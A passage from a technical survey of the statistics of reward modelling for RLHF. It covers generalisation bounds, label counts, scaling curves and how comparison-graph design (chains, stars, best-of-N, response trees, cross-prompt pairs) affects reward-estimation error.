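
Suppose the reward is linear in ten features and each weight can take one of 100 values, which gives 10²⁰ candidates. With B = 1 and 10,000 labels, 2D is 0.20. An excess log-loss of 0.02 corresponded to an error of at most 10 percentage points in predicted probabilities. Lowering 2D to that level takes about a million labels, because D shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

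The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. For infinite families, theorists replace ln|H| with another measure of complexity, commonly the VC dimension V for pair ordering. V is the largest number of pairs for which the family can produce every possible combination of answers, and it equals m for a linear reward with m features. The bound keeps the same form, a constant times √(V/n).

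### When the error falls faster

The square root appears because the proof treats the variability of the loss as fixed. But only the difference in loss between a candidate reward and the true reward matters, and that difference varies less from pair to pair as the candidate gets closer to the true reward.

For the logistic loss we can make this exact. The loss never changes by more than the gap does, so the variance of the difference is at most the mean squared gap error. If the true reward is in the family, the inequality from Pukdee and colleagues limits that error to 2/c times the excess log-loss, where c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, then gives

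excess log-loss ≤ (4/c + 8B/3) × ln(|H|/δ) / n.

In the ten-feature example with B = 1, this bound is also 0.20 at 10,000 labels, but it falls to 0.02 at 100,000 labels, whereas the standard bound falls to 0.02 only at a million. With B = 3, the constant 4/c is about 1,600, and the faster bound is lower than the standard bound only above 1.8 million labels. The faster rate therefore doesn't help a developer with a realistic budget if many pairs are lopsided.

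### Pairs that share responses

Both derivations assume independent pairs. This assumption fails when pairs share responses, as with the 36 pairs that the InstructGPT developers took from each ranking of nine responses. A set of n responses yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 responses yield 499,500. Statisticians call an average over all such pairs a U-statistic.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, analyse ranking rules trained on all the pairs. In their set-up every item has a score and the comparisons follow from the scores, so a pair's label has no noise of its own. Their basic bound on the excess ordering error is of order √(V/n), where n now counts items. If the items are shuffled and split into n/2 pairs with no item in common, the error rate on those pairs is an average of independent terms. Averaging this rate over every possible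 shuffle gives the error rate on all pairs, and averaging cannot make the deviations worse. With 1,000 items, the bound for all 499,500 pairs is therefore the same as for 500 independent pairs.

The actual precision is better than this guarantee, but often only slightly. Suppose a reward model misplaces one response in ten by half the length of the ranking, so that half of that response's comparisons come out wrong. If it scores all the other responses correctly, its pair-prediction error is 9.5%. The table shows how precisely this error can be estimated from noise-free comparisons on a sample of 1,000 responses.

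| Comparisons used | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 500 pairs, each response used once | 1.3 |
| 1,000 random pairs | 1.3 |
| 10,000 random pairs | 0.9 |
| All 499,500 pairs | 0.9 |
| All 990 pairs among 45 of the responses | 4.2 |

The errors come from individual responses, and the share of misplaced responses varies by chance from sample to sample. Drawing more pairs from the same responses does not reduce this variation.

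An average over randomly drawn pairs, as in the second and third rows, is an incomplete U-statistic. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that drawing a number of random pairs proportional to n preserves the 1/√n learning rate. They also show that drawing pairs at random is far better than taking all the pairs from a small subset of items, as in the last row.

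Their aim was to save computing time on data whose labels were already known. In reward modelling, labels are expensive and responses are almost free, so a developer has less reason to reuse responses. In the example, 1,000 pairs made from 2,000 different responses reduce the standard error to 0.9 points, about the same as 10,000 random pairs drawn from 1,000 responses. Noisy labels somewhat strengthen the case for reusing responses, because the error from label noise shrinks with the number of labels rather than the number of responses.

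Sharing items does have one theoretical advantage, which is that a faster rate can be proved under a weaker condition. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis obtain a rate of (V log n / n)^(1/(2−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the variance shrinks as a rule approaches the best one. At α = 0 this is the square-root rate again, up to the logarithm, and at α = 1 the error falls almost as 1/n. They work out the case where each item is either good or bad, with a probability that depends on its features. For independent pairs, the same reasoning requires those probabilities to differ by a fixed amount between any two items, which rules out near-ties. With all pairs, it is enough that the probabilities are spread out without sharp peaks. Any one item then nearly ties with only a few others, and these near-ties have little effect when averaged with its other comparisons.

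### The order of noisy near-ties

Ge and colleagues study passive sampling for linear rewards with m features, whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Without noise, a label depends only on which side of a plane the pair's feature difference falls, so older results on learning such planes apply. To get the pair-prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of

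(m + log(1/δ)) / ε

labels, whatever the distribution of pairs. For ten features, 5% error and 95% confidence, that is 260 times an unspecified constant. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B it is 82,000 times the constant.

Ge and colleagues consider noisy labels where the probability of a correct answer falls continuously to 50% as the gap shrinks to zero, as it does under Bradley–Terry. They prove that, with this kind of noise, any learner that can handle every distribution of pairs needs at least exponentially many labels in 1/ε.

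The proof uses a distribution that contains a single pair, whose two responses have such similar features that labellers pick the better one with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 50.005%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes hundreds of millions of labels. The exponential form is not essential, because making the responses still more alike raises the number of labels needed without limit while ε stays at 0.1.

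This is consistent with the standard bound because the two results measure error differently. Reversing the only pair gives an error of 100% when measured against the noise-free order. The same mistake raises the expected log-loss by about 0.00000002 and the rate of disagreement with new labels by less than 0.01 percentage points. It would make almost no difference to a developer who uses the reward model to pick good responses.

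A polynomial number of labels is again enough if the distribution meets two conditions. The first, the Tsybakov noise condition, limits the share of pairs on which labellers are close to guessing. At most a share A × t^(α/(1−α)) of the pairs may have a probability of a wrong label within t of one half. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability differs from one half by about a quarter of the gap in reward when the gap is small, so the condition holds with α = 1/2 if small gaps are evenly spread. Ge and colleagues also require feature vectors that are spread out in every direction, without sharp concentrations or heavy tails.

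Suppose 10% of pairs have gaps below 1, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean squared gap error is v. With the best choice of threshold, the threshold inequality shows that the pair-prediction error is at most 0.41 × v^(1/3). If v falls as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, halving this bound takes eight times as many labels.

### Perfect predictions with unknown weights

Weights that predict every label can still be far from the true weights, even without noise. Ge and colleagues construct a distribution in which one option in every pair is better on every feature. For a chatbot, one response in each pair might be both more correct and clearer. Since no weight is negative, the better option always wins, and any allowed weights predict every label. The labels are the same whether only correctness counts or only clarity does, so no algorithm can guarantee an estimate close to the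 true weights, however many labels it collects.

Noise of a known form removes this obstacle. Suppose the better response leads by 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on clarity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 69% of the time if only correctness counts and 55% if only clarity counts. With 200 labels, the standard error of the observed share is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two cases. Maximum-likelihood bounds such as the one from Zhu and colleagues rely on this extra information, so they depend on the noise model being right. Ge and colleagues also show that a learner that chooses its own pairs can recover the weights from noiseless labels.

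### Bounds for neural reward models

Counting weights gives hopeless answers for a network with billions of them, so recent work relies on other assumptions. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the true reward is a smooth function of d input numbers. They also assume a fixed, finite set of possible responses, rewards within a bounded range, and labelled pairs that connect all the responses well. For a network whose depth grows roughly with √n, the mean squared reward error then falls as

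n^(−β/(d+2β)),

apart from logarithmic factors, where β measures the smoothness of the reward. With β = 2 and ten inputs the exponent is −1/7, so halving the error takes 128 times as many labels. With 4,096 inputs it would take 2^2,050 times as many. The rate is so slow because it has to cover every smooth function of that many inputs.

Luo and colleagues then bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model scores highest. Their margin condition requires the best response to be a clear favourite on most prompts. Specifically, the share of prompts on which its winning probability is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). The regret is then at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). This power rises from 1/3 without the margin condition to nearly 1 when preferences are almost always clear.

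A simpler argument gives an exponent of 1/2 without a margin condition. Picking the wrong response loses at most the sum of the model's errors on the two responses, so the regret is at most √2 times the square root of the squared error. The new bound therefore has a better exponent only when α is above 1/2. Evenly spread small gaps give α = 1/2 exactly, so the margin condition helps only when near-ties are rarer than that.

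In simulations with ten inputs, two responses and about 16,000 training pairs, Luo and colleagues found that regret fell and then rose as networks grew, and that a wide range of sizes gave regret close to the lowest. When they made between 10% and 80% of the training labels nearly random, regret was higher and more variable. This second experiment tests label noise more than the margin condition, since the true rewards stayed the same.

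*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues; dated March 2025 in the paper's header but listed under 2026 in the ML Anthology index) bounds the parameter error instead. For each labelled pair, it takes the gradient of the predicted gap with respect to the network's d parameters. Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives a matrix like Σ in the linear case. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is above zero, the parameter error falls as √((d + log(1/δ))/n). For non-linear rewards, the earlier bound from Zhu and colleagues levelled off at a constant above zero, however much data was added. A second version of the new bound evaluates the matrix at the learned parameters, so a developer can compute the eigenvalue.

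The assumptions are demanding. The true reward must belong to the family, its derivatives must be bounded, the parameters must lie in a sufficiently small region, and the non-linear bound holds only above an unspecified number of labels. The eigenvalue condition is a bigger problem, because a matrix built from n pairs has rank at most n, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever the network has more parameters than labels. It is also zero for standard networks with ReLU units, however many labels there are, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated running robot, using a reward network with 84 parameters. Accuracy was 73% with the first 100 pairs. Adding 50 random samples raised it to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%.

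Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use algorithmic stability instead of counting parameters. If swapping one training example barely changes the learned model, its performance on new examples must be close to its performance in training. They assume a linear reward and feature coverage, meaning that the training prompts span almost all the feature directions that new prompts will use, and the uncovered remainder shrinks as 1/n. The trained policy's shortfall is then of order 1/√n, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. Matching that rate takes n² steps of ordinary gradient ascent, or n⁴ steps of the stochastic version that uses one prompt at a time.

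Here, however, n is the number of prompts, and the learner already knows the true reward of every response. The theorem bounds how well a policy generalises from some prompts to others. It can't be used to work out how many human labels a reward model needs.

### What measured curves look like

In one of the largest scaling experiments on preference data, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. On test sets of deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs. On questions with checkable answers, the largest model improved steadily, while the smallest did not improve on any of the six test sets. On sets of subjective judgements, more pairs did not reduce the loss at any model size.

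One reason is that forum votes and the subjective test sets are based on different preferences, such as for brevity or detail. The standard bound covers only new pairs from the same distribution as the training pairs. Accuracy did keep improving on held-out forum pairs. When the longer answer was preferred, the model was right 82% of the time almost from the start. When the shorter answer was preferred, accuracy started at 57% and grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

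Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three standard preference datasets, without the forum data. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, corrected for length and formatting.

| Test set | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes on chatbot answers | 63.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 71.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| Code | 57.7 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
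| Harmlessness | 72.7 | 69.7 | 62.9 |

The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The fall in the last row shows that a larger dataset can be worse for a given purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined did not outperform one trained on a curated mixture.

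For a single source of labels, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for accuracy on helpfulness comparisons. With D pairs and P model parameters,

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. The formula did not carry over to a dataset of text summaries, where the curves looked quite different.

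The cleanest recent curve comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labeller, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. No two pairs for the same prompt shared a response. Aouad and colleagues measured the gain in true reward from picking the response with the highest learned score, using the number of candidates that worked best for each model. This gain is not the same as accuracy. For the smallest model, curves in √(log n) and log n explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √n. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when Bradley–Terry noise reversed a third of the labels.

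These curves flatten more slowly than the theory suggests. If the remaining error fell as 1/√n, each tenfold increase in data would bring 32% of the improvement from the previous one. At the n^(−1/7) rate for smooth rewards with ten inputs, it would bring 72%. In the fitted curve from Aouad and colleagues, going from 30,000 to 300,000 pairs brings 89% of the improvement from going from 3,000 to 30,000. Under the logarithmic formula for accuracy, every tenfold increase brings the same improvement. This cannot continue forever because accuracy has an upper limit, but neither curve had clearly reached one.

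### Setting a labelling budget

None of these bounds is tight enough to determine how many labels to collect. For a linear reward with 4,096 features and 100 possible values per weight, the standard bound requires 15 million labels to guarantee that the model's rate of disagreement with new labels is within 5 percentage points of the best such model's. With 7,000 labels, the bound on that gap exceeds 100 percentage points. Yet the model that Wang and colleagues trained on 7,000 pairs came within three points of the one trained on 800,000 when predicting human votes. The bounds for neural networks either contain constants that nobody knows for a real reward model or require conditions that large networks do not meet.

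These bounds are useful qualitatively. They show which factors raise the number of labels needed, such as more free parameters, lopsided pairs and near-ties whose exact order matters. They also support spreading labels over many different responses.

A pilot is a more reliable way to set an actual budget. The developer can train on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 random pairs, plot accuracy on held-out pairs from the target distribution against the logarithm of the number of labels, and extend the curve by one or two doublings. The test set must be large enough to detect the improvement between successive models. If two successive models differ in correctness on 10% of the test pairs, detecting a one-point improvement at two standard errors takes about 4,000 test labels, as many as the largest training set in the pilot.

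## How the pattern of comparisons affects the error

With a fixed number of labels, a developer can compare every response with every other, compare them all with one reference response, or compare each only with its neighbour. This choice alone can change the error several-fold. A comparison graph shows which pairs were chosen: each response is a node, and an edge joins two responses if someone has labelled that pair. In the classical setting, each response has its own reward to estimate, and no features link one response to another.

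### Why the graph has to be connected

Suppose labellers have compared poems with poems and code samples with code samples, but never a poem with a code sample. Adding 5 to the reward of every poem changes none of the reward differences within the labelled pairs, so the training loss stays the same. More labels within the two groups won't determine the difference between a poem's reward and a code sample's. The labels determine every reward difference only if the graph linking compared items is connected, meaning that a path of labelled pairs leads from any item to any other.

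Maximum-likelihood rewards may not be finite even when the comparison graph is connected. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that they are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. An item that has won all its comparisons therefore gets an infinite reward. If each of nine items is compared with a tenth three times, and all ten are equally good, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the nine wins or loses all three comparisons. A penalty on large rewards keeps the estimates finite, but they then depend heavily on the penalty.

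Statisticians summarise the graph in a matrix called the Laplacian, L. The entry for items i and j is minus the share of labels spent on that pair, and each diagonal entry is the share of labels that involve that item. For any list e of errors in the rewards,

eᵀLe = the average over the labels of (e_i − e_j)².

This is the matrix Σ from the linear case, with one feature per item. L always has one zero eigenvalue, because labels determine rewards only up to a constant. It has a second zero eigenvalue exactly when the graph is disconnected, so the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how close the graph is to being disconnected.

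### Ten items with the same number of labels

This example has ten items and n labels. It assumes that each label measures the gap between two items directly, with noise of variance σ², which keeps the arithmetic exact. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this model alongside Bradley–Terry. A Bradley–Terry label on a near-tie gives about as much information as a measurement with σ² = 4.

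In a chain, each item is compared only with the next one. The labels are split evenly among nine pairs, so the estimated gap between neighbours has variance 9σ²/n. Variances add along a path, and the two end items are nine links apart, so the variance of their estimated gap is 81σ²/n. A star also has nine pairs, but each one compares an outer item with the same hub. Any two outer items are two links apart, so the variance of their estimated gap is 18σ²/n.

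If labellers compare all 45 pairs, each pair gets only n/45 labels, so the estimate from those labels alone has variance 45σ²/n. The pair can also be compared indirectly through each of the other eight items, which gives eight more estimates, each with variance 90σ²/n. Pooling all nine estimates reduces the variance to 9σ²/n, the same as for neighbours in the chain.

For rewards centred to sum to zero, the total squared error equals the sum of the squared gap errors over all 45 pairs, divided by ten. In units of σ²/n, the totals are:

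- All pairs: 45 × 9 / 10 = 40.5.
- Star: (9 × 9 + 36 × 18) / 10 = 72.9.
- Chain: the distances between all pairs add up to 165 links, so the total is 165 × 9 / 10 = 148.5.

These totals equal σ²/n times the sum of 1/λ over the Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues. Comparing all pairs gives nine eigenvalues of 2/9, while the star gives eight of 1/9 and one of 10/9. The chain's smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ₂, is only 0.011, and its reciprocal makes up 92 of the chain's sum of 148.5.

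The table adds two more patterns. One is a ring, which is the chain with an extra edge joining its ends. In the other, each item is compared with three others, and any two items that aren't compared with each other have one comparison partner in common.

| Pattern | Pairs labelled | Largest gap variance (σ²/n) | Total squared error (σ²/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 9 | 40.5 |
| Three opponents each | 15 | 12 | 49.5 |
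| Star | 9 | 18 | 72.9 |
| Ring | 10 | 25 | 82.5 |
| Chain | 9 | 81 | 148.5 |

Moving a tenth of the labels to close the chain into a ring cuts the total error by 44%. Comparing each item with three others gives most of the benefit of comparing all pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with 900 labels and nearly equal rewards, the estimated reward gap between any two items has a standard error of 0.2 if labellers compare all pairs. If they compare only neighbours in the chain, the standard error for the gap between its two ends is 0.6, and reducing it to 0.2 would take 8,100 labels.

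These differences would not show up in held-out labels on the same pairs, because the mean squared gap error on the labelled pairs is 9σ²/n for all five patterns. Over all 45 pairs, the error is still 9σ²/n if labellers compared every pair, but it is 16.2σ²/n for the star and 33σ²/n for the chain. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that, for Bradley–Terry and similar models with d items, the error on the labelled pairs is of order dσ²/n for any connected graph, if the rewards stay within a fixed range.

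### How the error grows with the number of items

For the rewards themselves, the graph matters. Shah and colleagues bound the expected total squared error by a constant times

σ²d / (λ₂n),

where the constant depends on the range of the rewards. They also prove that, with enough labels, no method can guarantee an error below a smaller constant times σ²d²/n on any graph. All pairs and the star both reach this order. The star's average gap variance is never more than twice that of all pairs. The chain's disadvantage keeps growing, and with 100 items its average gap variance is 34 times that of all pairs.

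Bounds based on λ₂ can be far too pessimistic because they replace every larger eigenvalue with λ₂. For the ten-item chain, this gives a total of 827σ²/n instead of 148.5σ²/n. According to *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023), most earlier bounds for general graphs have this weakness, and the relevant quantity is effective resistance.

The term comes from electrical networks. Imagine each label as a one-ohm resistor between two items. Resistances add up along a path, while parallel routes lower the total. In the ten-item example, the variance of a gap is exactly σ² times the resistance between the two items. Han and colleagues extend this to Bradley–Terry labels. If R is the resistance between two items and the rewards stay within a fixed range, the error in their gap is at most a constant times

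√(R log d) + (log d)² / (nλ₂).

The bound holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − 1/d², provided nλ₂ grows faster than (log d)². The extra term accounts for the curvature of the logistic function and shrinks faster as labels accumulate. Han and colleagues also consider designs that include each pair at random with probability at least p. If dp grows faster than (log d)², the errors in all gaps shrink to zero however unevenly the other labels are distributed, even if popular items have far more labels than others.

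A chain of comparisons between items sorted by quality can estimate the gap between its two ends more accurately than direct comparisons of those ends, because a label on a lopsided pair carries little information and acts like a larger resistor. For two items with a true gap of 6, n direct labels estimate the gap with a variance of about 405/n. If two intermediate items split the gap into three steps of 2, spreading the same n labels evenly over the steps reduces the variance to about 86/n. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that the bounds from Shah and colleagues allow for the worst placement of items on the graph.

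### When features connect the responses

Chatbot leaderboards fit the classical setting well. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) describes one that compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, however, a response typically appears in only one pair, so 10,000 labels cover 20,000 responses and the graph has 10,000 separate pieces. These pieces are connected only through the reward model's features. If the model learns from some pairs that correctness raises the reward, it applies this to the others.

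Pukdee and colleagues extend λ₂ to this case with a connectivity constant, λ_conn. For any two reward functions f and g in the family being fitted, take the ratio

The ratio is the mean squared difference between the gaps of f and g on the labelled pairs, divided by the average over prompts of the variance of f − g across target responses to the same prompt.

The constant is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on everything people labelled but disagree on the target distribution. With a separate reward for each of the ten items and a uniform target, the constant equals 10λ₂, which is 2.2 for all pairs, 1.1 for the star and 0.11 for the chain. For linear rewards, it corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features. The constant is zero in the earlier example where correctness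 and length always varied together.

Suppose the family contains the true reward and all its rewards are bounded. With probability 1 − δ, the bound is then

mean squared gap error on the target ≤ C / (c × λ_conn) × (𝓡 + M√(ln(2/δ)/n)).

Here c is the curvature constant of the logistic loss, M depends on the range of the rewards, and C is an unspecified constant. The Rademacher complexity 𝓡 measures how well the family's gaps could fit random coin flips on the labelled pairs. It usually falls as 1/√n, so doubling the connectivity improves the bound as much as quadrupling the number of labels. Applying the earlier threshold argument gives a bound on the pair-prediction error that also depends on the margin, which is what Pukdee and colleagues call the size of the true reward gap.

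They tested the idea on their 16-item synthetic problem by changing how they drew the rejected responses. Very easy and very hard rejected responses both lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, since the constant reflects the worst pair of functions in the family and the true reward may be easier to learn. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped when the true gaps were large, but could not make up for small gaps.

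To test on real data, they trained four linear rewards on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, with labels from a strong reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
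| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has smaller margins than the two safety-focused datasets above it but much better connectivity, and it gives higher accuracy. Accuracy follows connectivity only loosely, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labelled them, so we cannot tell from four rows how much of the difference in accuracy comes from connectivity.

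### Pairing the best of N responses

Many developers generate N responses to a prompt, pick the best and pair it with one of the others. With N = 2 this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N increases the margin but can reduce connectivity.

Exact formulas can be derived if the judge is perfect and the rejected response is drawn separately from the same language model. The data then follow a Bradley–Terry model, whose rewards rank the responses correctly. A response's reward is the logarithm of a ratio, its probability of being the best of N divided by its probability of being drawn from the model. This is roughly (N − 1) ln u plus a constant, where u is the share of the model's responses that are worse. The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 for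 N = 2, 1.8 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16. These gaps reflect the sampling procedure, so they no longer show how often people would disagree about the two responses.

Developers usually take the chosen and rejected responses from the same N responses, so the rejected one is never better. In that case, a perfect judge produces labels with no noise, and rewards would grow without limit unless they were bounded. For bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the one from the exact formula as N grows.

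Connectivity falls because weak responses are rarely compared with each other. Both members of a pair fall in the bottom half only if all N responses do, which happens 25% of the time for N = 2, 6% for N = 4 and 0.0015% for N = 16. If the rejected response is drawn separately, the graph approaches a star around the best response as N grows. If it is the worst of N, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses. The guaranteed minimum connectivity for the star case shrinks exponentially with N, but the upper bound includes a part that does not depend on N. The actual loss of connectivity may be much milder, since a star still connects every response.

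The accuracy bound divides the estimation error by N²λ_conn. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a synthetic test, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points with 131,072 pairs, but larger values of N did better with few pairs. With real prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. On these prompts, larger values of N never did worse than smaller ones, even with many labels.

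This comparison counts each training pair as one label, which understates the work for human judges. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, or 15 when N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues give the number as log₂N, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would therefore need 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2, and the developer could have trained on all 30,720. A large N saves human effort only when people can pick the best of many at a glance, as they perhaps can with images.

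Developers can also change which responses they generate. The gap between two responses grows faster with N when more of the model's responses fall between them in quality. In tests with N = 4, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it. The important comparisons in that dataset are between harmful and acceptable answers.

### Responses that share an opening

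In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose generating the responses to a prompt as a tree. The language model writes an opening, continues it in two ways, and then branches again. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete response, so many responses share their first sentences. Usually, the model writes each response independently. In both cases, labellers compare randomly drawn pairs.

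Qiu and colleagues' theory uses a graph with two kinds of edges. Some join labelled pairs, and others join responses whose rewards should be related given what a pretrained model has already learned, for instance because the responses are similar in meaning. Each edge has a variance, and the inference distance between two responses is the smallest total variance along any path between them. The theory uses this distance as a proxy for the uncertainty in their reward gap.

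Unlike effective resistance, this proxy leaves out the evidence from all but the best path between two items. For the ten items, the best path between any two in the all-pairs design is the direct edge, with variance 45σ²/n. The best-path variance averaged over all pairs is 33σ²/n for the chain and 16.2σ²/n for the star. The proxy would therefore rank the all-pairs design last, although it is the best of the three.

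For a dataset of D pairs, the theory compares upper bounds on the average inference distance. Suppose that dividing the responses into M clusters of similar ones reduces the average distance within a cluster in proportion to M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. This is the fastest of the three kinds of decline that Qiu and colleagues consider, and they take it as a sign of a diverse task. If the similarity edges remain very uncertain, the bound for trees is lower by a factor of

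(log D)^(1−α) / log log D.

If their uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the bound for independent responses is lower by a factor of (log D)^(2α/(2+α)). For the less diverse tasks in the analysis, the two bounds are of the same order.

These results hardly predict which method will work better on a real dataset. With 20,000 pairs and α = 0.5, and ignoring unknown constants, the error bound is 1.4 times smaller for trees in one regime and 2.5 times smaller for independent responses in the other. At α = 0.9, the bound for trees is larger even in the regime where trees are supposed to do better. The actual error may also be far below its upper bound, so a smaller upper bound does not prove that a method is better.

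Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on conversation, grade-school mathematics and dialogue summaries, using about 20,000 pairs per dataset, labelled by GPT-4. They trained a policy against each reward model with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 then judged the policies' answers to new prompts. The policies from tree data won 74% of the comparisons on conversation, 63% on mathematics and 58% on summaries, or 65% on average. GPT-4 could have favoured policies trained on its own labels, but both methods used them. Qiu and colleagues also checked the mathematics results against known answers, and accuracy was 51% with tree data and 43% with independent responses.

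The experiment does not isolate the pattern of comparisons, because several other things changed with it:

- Sampling: for trees, the randomness setting (temperature) started at 1.4 and mostly fell with depth. For independent responses it stayed at 1.2.
- Labelling: when two responses shared an opening, GPT-4 saw it as part of the context and judged only what followed. This may have made the differences easier to spot.
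- Length: tree responses were 15% shorter for conversation and 13% shorter for mathematics, but 16% longer for summaries. The labelling instructions told GPT-4 to watch for wordy answers.

The results are good evidence that the whole procedure worked in these three tasks. A cleaner test of the pairing itself would generate one pool of tree responses and vary only how they are paired, for example by comparing pairs that share a long opening with pairs that split at the first branch. The labeller would have to see every response in the same format.

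### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, which leaves the difference in reward between prompts undetermined. Sun and colleagues question whether the prompts need to match. In their theory, the reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and response together. The Bradley–Terry loss needs only two such embeddings, and the paper's error bound for neural networks does not require them to come from the same prompt.

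The experiments used six language models and two datasets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied 40,000 noisy labels for pairs of responses, either to the same prompt or to randomly chosen prompts. Each reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and the labelling model scored the picks. Training on comparisons across prompts generally led to higher-scoring picks.

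Labels across prompts helped more when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt labels often produced reward models that barely improved the picks, while labels across prompts improved them a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, same-prompt labels left little room for improvement. Randomly drawn pairs of responses to one prompt differed in score nearly as little as the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

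Connecting the prompts cannot by itself explain the gain, because picking the best response to a prompt does not depend on how prompts compare with each other. The gain more likely comes from comparing more varied responses, since two similar responses have similar features and a label on them contains little information about what makes a response good. However, the theory assumes that few pairs are extremely lopsided, which is a reason not to pair responses that differ too much.

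A reward model can score any two responses, but people may find it hard to compare responses to different prompts, such as a decent poem and a correct but clumsy piece of code. Labellers would have to read two prompts instead of one, and they might disagree about whether to allow for the difficulty of the task. They could also judge the prompts instead of the responses, for instance by preferring any answer to a harmless question over a careful refusal of a dangerous request. The simulated labels avoid these problems because the same scoring function labelled the pairs and judged the results. If that function had itself been trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its training data would not have determined how it scores responses to one prompt relative to responses to another.

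Until someone repeats the experiment with human labellers, it is safer to look for variety among responses to the same prompt. A developer can generate more responses than needed and pair ones that clearly differ. This keeps the comparison easy for labellers, and the results for best-against-worst pairs suggest that it captures much of the gain.

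## Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

Developers can choose a batch of pairs in advance using experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which measurements to take on a fixed budget. If the reward is linear in known features, the features of the chosen pairs largely determine how precise the reward estimates will be, whatever the labels are.

A pair (A, B) has feature difference z = φ(A) − φ(B) and reward gap θ·z, where θ is a list of d unknown weights.

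### Directions that the pairs never vary

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ for any set of n pairs chosen without looking at the labels. With probability 1 − δ,

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take under assumed limits on the features and weights. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square gap error on the labelled pairs. When the number of features, d, is large, doubling it roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the same bound.

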